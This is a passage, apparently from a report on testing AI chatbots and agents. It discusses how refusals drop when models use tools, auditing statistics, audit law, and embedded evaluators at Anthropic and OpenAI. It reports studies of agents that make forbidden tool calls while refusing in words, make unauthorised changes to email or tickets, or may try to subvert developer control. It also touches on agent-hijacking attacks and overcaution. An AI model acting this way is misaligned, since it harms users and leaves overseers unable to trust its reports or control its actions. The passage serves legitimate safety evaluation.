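Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave AgentHarm requests to eight open models, first in chat and then with tools and an instruction to use them. The refusal rate fell for every model, least for Gemma-4-12B (from 93.5% to 78.0%) and most for Llama-3.1-8B (from 94.1% to 9.6%). In one version of the test, the models could see the tools but were told to answer in prose, and this alone produced between 35% and 88% of the drop.

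Some of the difference may come from the test itself, because the requests were written for agents and a chatbot without an email tool can't send an email. In chat, Gemma-4-12B also refused about 82% of the harmless requests, and more than half of those refusals cited only missing tools. Missing tools explain little of the drop in refusals of harmful requests, since at most about 5% of any model's chat replies to those requests cited missing tools alone. But Gemma-4-12B's refusals of harmless requests suggest that a high refusal rate in chat can reflect general reluctance as well as good judgement.

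The scoring also differed. An AI judge identified refusals in chat, while a program checked whether the agent had called the harmful tool. If an agent tried to comply but called the wrong tool, the program would not have counted it as complying. This would make the drop look smaller than it was.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found a similar drop for Llama 3.1 8B, from 58% in chat to 3% as an agent on the same requests. They traced much of the drop to the format of the tool descriptions, which harnesses usually write in JSON, a structured data format. They measured how well the model's internal activity distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 in chat, 0.74 with JSON descriptions, and 0.89 when they rewrote the descriptions as plain text.

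One safeguard assesses each request using plain-text descriptions before the agent can act. Across four models, it raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. Developers may therefore be able to close much of the gap between chat and agent behavior without retraining the model.

Tool descriptions probably don't explain every case, though. When Lee and colleagues switched off Biomni's tools, their automated attack still succeeded on 60% of requests with GPT-5.5, compared with 56% when the tools were on.

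### Changes in both directions

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 384 harmful requests, each written in matching chat and agent versions. It scored the agents with 20 mechanical rules, such as whether a tool call asked for protected data. The last column shows its main measure, the share of requests refused in chat whose agent version led to an unsafe tool call.

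| | Not refused in chat | Unsafe tool call as an agent | Unsafe tool call among requests refused in chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

The last column shows that refusing a request in chat doesn't guarantee safe behaviour with tools. But the column leaves out requests that the model answered in chat and handled safely as an agent, so it includes only changes for the worse. In the first two columns, which cover all the requests, three of the five models failed less often as agents. These two columns aren't fully comparable, because a chat reply can be harmless without being a refusal. Still, the results don't show that agents are riskier overall.

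The prompts also differed in wording. The agent versions mentioned tools and the chat versions didn't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of a prompt that suggests using them.

### Refusing in words but not in actions

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) scored agents' words and actions separately. They tested six models in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and finance, and collected 17,420 usable runs. In some runs, the agent made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final message. When the instructions encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, it made a forbidden call alongside 211 of its 266 refusals (79%).

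Most of the harmful prompts were adversarial, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. But an auditor still needs a record of the tool calls, because if she had read only the final messages, she would have counted all 266 runs as refusals.

### Failure that looks like safety

An agent that refuses a harmful task and one that attempts it but gets stuck both leave the task unfinished. AgentHarm's results make it possible to tell them apart. If an agent refuses a share r of the tasks and earns an average score s on the rest, its harm score is roughly

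H = (1 − r) × s.

Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused similar shares of the tasks, 75.5% and 78.4%, but their harm scores were 7.4% and 15.7%. On the tasks they didn't refuse, the older model scored 29.3% and the newer one 69.5%. If the older model had also scored 69.5% on those tasks, its overall harm score would have been about 17%. An auditor who compared only the overall harm scores would have concluded that the older model was more cautious, though its lower score was mostly due to a lack of skill.

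*SafeArena* (2025), a benchmark for web agents, likewise reports refusals separately from completed tasks. It found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed fewer harmful tasks than other models partly because it refused many more of them.

In the chemistry test, GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of direct requests on its own but only 8.7% inside DrugAgent. Its harmful replies did not increase, and the published totals don't show what the other replies contained. If many were failed attempts to help, a more capable model in the same harness might do more harm.

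Some models also rarely use their tools. Command R 7B made a tool call on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It made a call on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results in the test by Cartagena and Teixeira are harder to interpret. With neutral instructions, it avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage came mainly from avoiding tools. But avoiding tools is often the right response to a harmful request, and excluding those runs removes the clearest refusals. Comparing how often each model completes harmless tasks would help distinguish caution from passivity.

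### Changes nobody asked for

An agent can also do harm while carrying out an ordinary request. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one type of task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent may also comment on a linked internal ticket.

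Each task specifies which changes the user authorised, and a program counts any other changes the agent made. This count shows whether the agent exceeded its instructions, but it doesn't measure how much damage the agent did.

Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and about half of those runs affected someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both achieved the goal in about 88% of runs, so a test of task completion would not have separated them, but they made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and 23.9% of runs respectively.

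The paper reports that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. This figure is misleadingly high because it includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. Those tasks had no goal to check, so every run on them counted as successful, including the 38.8% in which the agent made a change without asking. On the other 156 tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

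Agents made unauthorised changes even when they failed the task. The published totals imply that this happened in about 36% of failed runs, probably in many cases because the agent had changed the wrong item.

### Later steps and confirmation

Testing only an agent's first step can exaggerate the risk. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) found that phone-controlling agents refused far more often over a whole task than at the first step, because some began a harmful task and stopped partway. Whether stopping prevents the harm depends on what the agent has already done. When Rodríguez and colleagues compared single exchanges with full AgentHarm runs, four models refused more often in the full runs and four refused less often.

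Products can also ask the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it. This could prevent many of the unauthorised changes in office tasks, though it would do little to stop a user who wants the harmful result. AgentHarm's standard instructions told agents not to ask the user follow-up questions, so its results don't show how well confirmation works.

When Cartagena and Teixeira told GPT-5.2 to verify that each action was authorised and appropriate, the share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73%. They also tested software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the software as without it, but with neutral instructions, the share of runs that exposed personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. An auditor who tests an agent with such controls should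 therefore record both what the agent attempted and what happened.

### Separate results from developers

Anthropic's 2026 system cards report chat and agent tests separately, and the two sets of results don't always change in the same way. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5's overall chat safety as comparable to Sonnet 4.6's. In cybersecurity tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 gave some worse responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm, while its safety scores for coding and computer use were between those of two earlier models.

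A buyer who read only the chat results for Sonnet 5 would have missed both changes in Claude Code. But the chat and agent tests cover different kinds of requests, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure how much riskier a model becomes when it acts as an agent.

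## How deep to test, and what auditors may test

No auditor can follow every interaction path through a chatbot, so she has to decide which ones to try and when to stop. Methods from survey sampling and ecology can help her decide and roughly estimate what she has missed. The law, the company's terms and any access agreement also limit what she can test and publish.

### How many paths to try

An auditor can use the formula behind the 3/n rule to work out in advance how many paths to try. If a behaviour appears on a share p of paths, her chance of missing it in n random tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it appears on 5% of paths, she has a 36% chance of missing it in 20 tries, and would need 59 tries to reduce that chance to 5%. If it appears on 1% of paths, she would need 299 tries to reach the same 5% chance.

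These numbers hold only if the behaviour occurs every time she tries an affected path and she always notices it. Suppose instead that a leak affects 5% of paths and occurs on half of the visits to them, and that her search software misses it one time in five. She detects it on only 2% of tries (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8). Her chance of missing it in 20 tries is 67%, and she needs 149 tries to bring that down to 5%.

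She might prefer to keep testing until 59 paths in a row reveal nothing new. This rule is weaker than it looks, because every new finding starts another run, and each run gives her another chance to stop too early. Fixing the number of paths in advance avoids this problem.

To choose paths at random, an auditor also needs a list of them, and can make one by combining settings. For example, four account states, five actions, three conversation lengths, two consent choices and two countries give 240 combinations. If a leak occurs in only one of them, an auditor who tests 20 at random has a 92% chance of missing it.

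Software testers often choose combinations so that every *pair* of settings appears together at least once. For this list, 20 such combinations are enough, and they would catch any consistent leak that depends on only two settings, such as the one on Grok that required both a shared link and accepted cookies. They could still miss a leak that depends on three. The share of these combinations that leak also doesn't estimate how often ordinary users are affected, because the auditor picked them for coverage.

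### When new findings become rare

A *discovery curve* plots the number of different findings against the number of paths tested. It usually rises quickly at first, then flattens as later paths repeat earlier findings. The exact shape depends on the order of the tests, so it is best to average the curve over many random orders.

Suppose an auditor tests 50 paths and sees 20 companies receiving data, six of which appear on only one path. Averaged over every order in which she could have tested the paths, the last path added 6/50 = 0.12 new companies, so she can expect roughly one new company for every eight or nine further paths. She can then decide whether finding another company is worth testing that many more paths.

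A curve that has flattened for one kind of depth can rise again when the auditor tries another kind. In the test of nine leaky chatbots, for example, scrolling and clicking revealed nothing new, but reopening an old chat did. Auditors would therefore learn more from separate curves for conversation length, account history and add-ons than from one combined curve.

The same counts give an estimate of the total. Ecologists use the *Chao1* formula to estimate how many species live in an area, including those nobody has seen:

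S + f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number seen, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. Here it gives 20 + 36/6 = 26, so the auditor has probably missed about six companies.

To see why this works, suppose company j would appear λⱼ times on average in an audit of this size. If appearances follow a Poisson distribution, the company has probability e^(−λⱼ) of never appearing, λⱼe^(−λⱼ) of appearing once, and λⱼ²e^(−λⱼ)/2 of appearing twice. Adding these up over all companies gives the expected values of f₀ (the number unseen), f₁ and f₂. Applied to these sums, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂). The formula therefore estimates a minimum, and it is exact only if all companies are equally common.

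Strictly, Chao1 is for counts of individual sightings. Chao2, the version for counts of paths, multiplies the added term by (n − 1)/n. With n = 50 paths, that gives 25.9, so the difference hardly matters here.

Three assumptions matter more: the auditor draws her paths at random from one pool, the set of recipients doesn't change during the audit, and she identifies each company correctly. If one of the six companies seen once was a mistake, the estimate falls from 26 to about 23. Even if every assumption holds, the usual 95% interval runs from 21 to 54. The estimate also leaves out companies that receive data only on paths outside the pool, or only from the chatbot company's own servers.

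Some websites send the browser a *content security policy*, which lists the outside domains a page may load code from or contact. Bekos and colleagues counted 66 third-party domains in You.com's policy, 57 in QuillBot's and 56 in Claude's. The policy doesn't show that any data went to these domains, so an auditor can't add them to her list of recipients on that basis. But if an advertising domain appears in the policy and never in her traffic, she may not have found the step that triggers contact with it.

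### Testing many products briefly and a few thoroughly

An auditor who wants to describe a whole market can use *two-stage sampling*. She gives every product a shallow test, then gives a deep test to a few chosen at random.

Suppose a shallow test of 40 chatbots finds leaks in 12. The auditor picks 10 of the other 28 at random, tests them deeply, and finds leaks in two. If the same share holds for all 28, the estimated total is

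12 + 28 × 2/10 = 17.6,

or 44% of the chatbots, compared with 30% from the shallow test alone.

Two leaks in ten tests is not much evidence, though. An exact 95% interval for the number of leaky chatbots among the 28 runs from 2 to 13, so the total could be from 14 to 25. The lower end is the number she has already found. If she tested 20 of the 28 and the share with leaks stayed the same, the standard error would fall from about 3.0 chatbots to 1.4.

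If a shallow test takes one hour and a deep test takes twelve, the two-stage audit takes 160 hours, compared with 480 hours for testing all 40 chatbots deeply.

The ten must be chosen at random. If the auditor chose the chatbots that looked most suspicious, she would probably find more leaks, but she could no longer apply their leak rate to the rest. She should also give the deep test to a few of the 12 that failed the shallow one, because the calculation assumes that all 12 leak. When two teams audited the same chatbots, the one-prompt audit reported leaks on Claude and SeaArt that the longer sessions did not.

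To estimate the average harm rate, she would draw the deep sample from all 40 chatbots. Suppose the 40 average 4% in the shallow test, and those in the deep sample average 5% in the shallow test and 3% in the deep one. The deep test's average is two points lower, so she would subtract two points from 4% and estimate a rate of 2% for all 40.

Auditors can also save time by asking fewer questions. Six of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used contain 28,659 questions, and the team used a published selection of 858 designed to preserve most of the information. With the other three benchmarks included and every question asked five times, each system still needed 7,290 queries through its chat interface. At the team's limit of 150 queries every three hours, that takes about six days of continuous testing, and the team paused for two hours whenever it hit a rate limit.

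### Choosing paths by usage or by severity

To estimate how often ordinary users encounter harm, an auditor should give more tests to the paths they use most. For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate comes from making the number of tests on path i proportional to

wᵢ × √(rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)) / √cᵢ,

where wᵢ and rᵢ are again the path's share of uses and its harm rate, and cᵢ is the cost of one test. She doesn't know the harm rates yet, so she has to guess them or run a small pilot.

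In the invented product, the entry point accounts for 70% of uses. If the harm rate is 4% at the entry point and 10% on deeper paths, and a deep test costs nine times as much as a shallow one, the formula assigns only 18% of the tests to the deeper paths. Those tests still use about two-thirds of the budget.

Sampling conversations in proportion to usage is a poor way to find the worst thing a product can do. If 1% of conversations involve a connected bank account, only about 1% of the sample will too, although a mistake there could empty the account. An auditor should test that path much more often, but then she can't simply pool the results.

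Suppose an auditor finds two harms in 100 ordinary chats and ten in 100 chats with a connected bank account. The pooled rate is 6%, but if only 1% of actual chats have a connected bank account, the rate weighted by usage is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 10% = 2.1%. She could publish the weighted rate and the banking rate separately, and leave out the pooled rate.

### What the law requires

Of the laws in force, the EU's Digital Services Act has fairly detailed rules on audits. They apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. These companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. If the auditor could not examine something, the report must explain why. Under the Commission's more detailed audit rules, samples should be representative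 and take account of personalisation and of changes to the service during the audited period.

Those rules would suit a chatbot audit well, but they apply only if the Commission has designated the chatbot or the service it belongs to. Even then, the auditor checks compliance with the Act's obligations, which is a narrower task than looking for any harmful behaviour.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter for the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators in most cases and to test models under conditions that match their expected use, including the tools the models will have. The chapter focuses on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a thorough evaluation under it might not check whether an advertising company receives the titles of people's chats.

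Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. How much these audits reveal about products will depend on what the auditors test, because an auditor can check that a company followed its own safety procedures without testing its chatbot.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. It gives its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

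| Level | Typical length | Typical access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some access to model internals; safety documents; staff interviews | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
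| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Full access, with tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It said in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

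A higher level gives the auditor more access to the company, but she doesn't necessarily follow longer interaction paths. An auditor at the first level works mainly through the API, so she could miss everything the chat interface adds. The paper warns against this kind of mistake, noting that a company may change a filter or the routing for only some users or at certain times of day, and that a test configuration may differ from the product. At the second level, auditors check that the model they tested is the one the company has deployed.

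Inside access is most valuable for questions that outside tests can't answer at all. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* says that an auditor can't establish an upper limit on a system's capabilities without access to versions that lack the usual safeguards. Testing the public interface also reveals little about whether someone could steal the model from the company's servers.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

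In autumn 2026, two developers began bringing outside evaluators into their offices, with little precedent to follow. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a partnership in September, said that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

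METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR had the right to say that this evidence had been redacted, and its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

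A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December to provide the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Redactions had mattered less in an earlier METR exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. The two exercises had different subjects, so the difference may have little to do with access. But evaluators who see more of a company's secrets will probably have more evidence they can't publish.

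OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR, Transluce, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Their assignments differ. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, according to the announcement as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish some.

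Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. The pilot gives Transluce six weeks of access to a handful of models and to selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides any requests for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce controls the rest of its report and will disclose which requests OpenAI declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted version. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot.

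Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's publication terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

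Critics objected that the access fell short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

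EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The narrower scope may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect such actions. An inconclusive result would not be evidence that the models are safe.

There is still a strong argument for testing from inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks could arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. Many also depend on the company's procedures, including whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Testing the finished model shortly before release would miss both. Apollo carries out such evaluations itself, so it has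 an interest in the conclusion, but testing through a public chat window could not show what happens during internal use or whether the monitoring is complete.

OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Those assessments are unlikely to reveal whether ChatGPT sends chat titles to advertisers or behaves differently after six months of stored memories, so someone still has to test the product.

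### The case for shallow audits

An auditor who uses only a browser and a new account needs no access agreement, so the company doesn't approve her staff, read her report in advance or redact her evidence. The two large audits of chatbot websites worked this way. Several companies removed or changed trackers after such findings or after lawsuits about the same practices.

Shallow audits are also easier to repeat. If one team reports that a chatbot sent a prompt to an advertising company, another team can try the same prompt the next day. Nobody outside the two organisations can check METR's redacted evidence this way. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important alongside access.

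Repeating tests often helps because products change. In the example with 40 chatbots, the 480 hours needed for one deep test of each would cover a shallow test of all 40 every month for a year. The monthly tests would miss anything that requires a deeper path, but they could detect a tracker that a company added in April, which a single deep audit in March could not.

If companies know exactly which steps auditors take in a shallow test, they can clean up the results of those steps and leave the rest, much as Meta staff allegedly did with searches in the company's ad library. An auditor can reduce this risk by varying her prompts and adding a few random deep tests. She can also include easy steps that often reveal problems, such as reopening an old chat.

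Deep tests take so many steps that auditors usually want to automate them, which makes them more likely to conflict with a product's terms of service. Breaking the terms isn't necessarily illegal, but the company can close the account or threaten to sue. An auditor can replace a new account in a few minutes, but losing one with months of history could end the study. Bekos and colleagues ran their sessions by hand, which kept them close to ordinary use but limited how many they could do.

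Agents and add-ons complicate permission further because they involve other companies' services. OpenAI, for example, pays people who report certain safety problems in its products, but its permission to test isn't always enough. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, tests of risks involving MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, must also comply with the terms of any third parties involved.

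The programme also requires that attacks which hijack an agent work at least half of the time. This makes reports easier to confirm, but it excludes an attack that succeeds in 30% of attempts, even though an attacker who tried it three times would succeed at least once about 66% of the time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends *safe harbours*, which would protect researchers who test in good faith and follow established practices. The EU's code of practice includes a limited version. Companies that sign the code agree not to retaliate against outside evaluators they give access to, if those evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service. This may not protect a researcher who simply opens an account.

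### What a scope statement should list

Whatever depth an auditor chooses, readers need to know what she tested before they can apply her results. A short scope statement can tell them. For the invented chatbot, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Entry points | Free version of the web chat, default settings; no mobile app or API |
| Account state | New adult accounts; memory on but empty; no connected apps; browser without cookies |
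| Steps | Accept the cookie banner, send one prompt, wait for the reply, open a new chat, reopen the first; 300 sessions, with 300 different prompts |
| Dates and place | 2 to 9 March, from Germany; model name as displayed |
| Untested paths | Conversations longer than one turn; accounts with a history; accounts of minors; shared links; transfers between companies' servers |

Bekos and colleagues come close to this. They list the steps of each session, the browser's starting state, the default settings, the dates and the location. They also say that they covered only websites with free accounts, and that mobile apps may use different trackers. A reader who uses one of these chatbots on a phone can see that the results may not apply to her.

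Auditors should report dates specific enough to match results with updates. The audit by Wang and colleagues lasted eleven weeks, so they report a separate collection period for each combination of model and benchmark. If a company changed one model in April, readers can tell which results came before the change.

An auditor can also specify when her findings expire. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that the conclusion lapse when one of them changes materially. Outsiders often won't know when that happens, so they could instead repeat a small part of the test every month and mark the full results as out of date if the model's answers change.

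An auditor can never list every untested path, but she should at least list the common ones and explain why she didn't test them. She may have run out of time, failed to get past a login, or decided that the terms of service ruled out a test. Transluce's promise to report the requests that OpenAI declined is a good model for audits with inside access. With such a list, the customer in the example above, who has talked to the chatbot every evening for six months, could see at once that nobody had tested an account like his.
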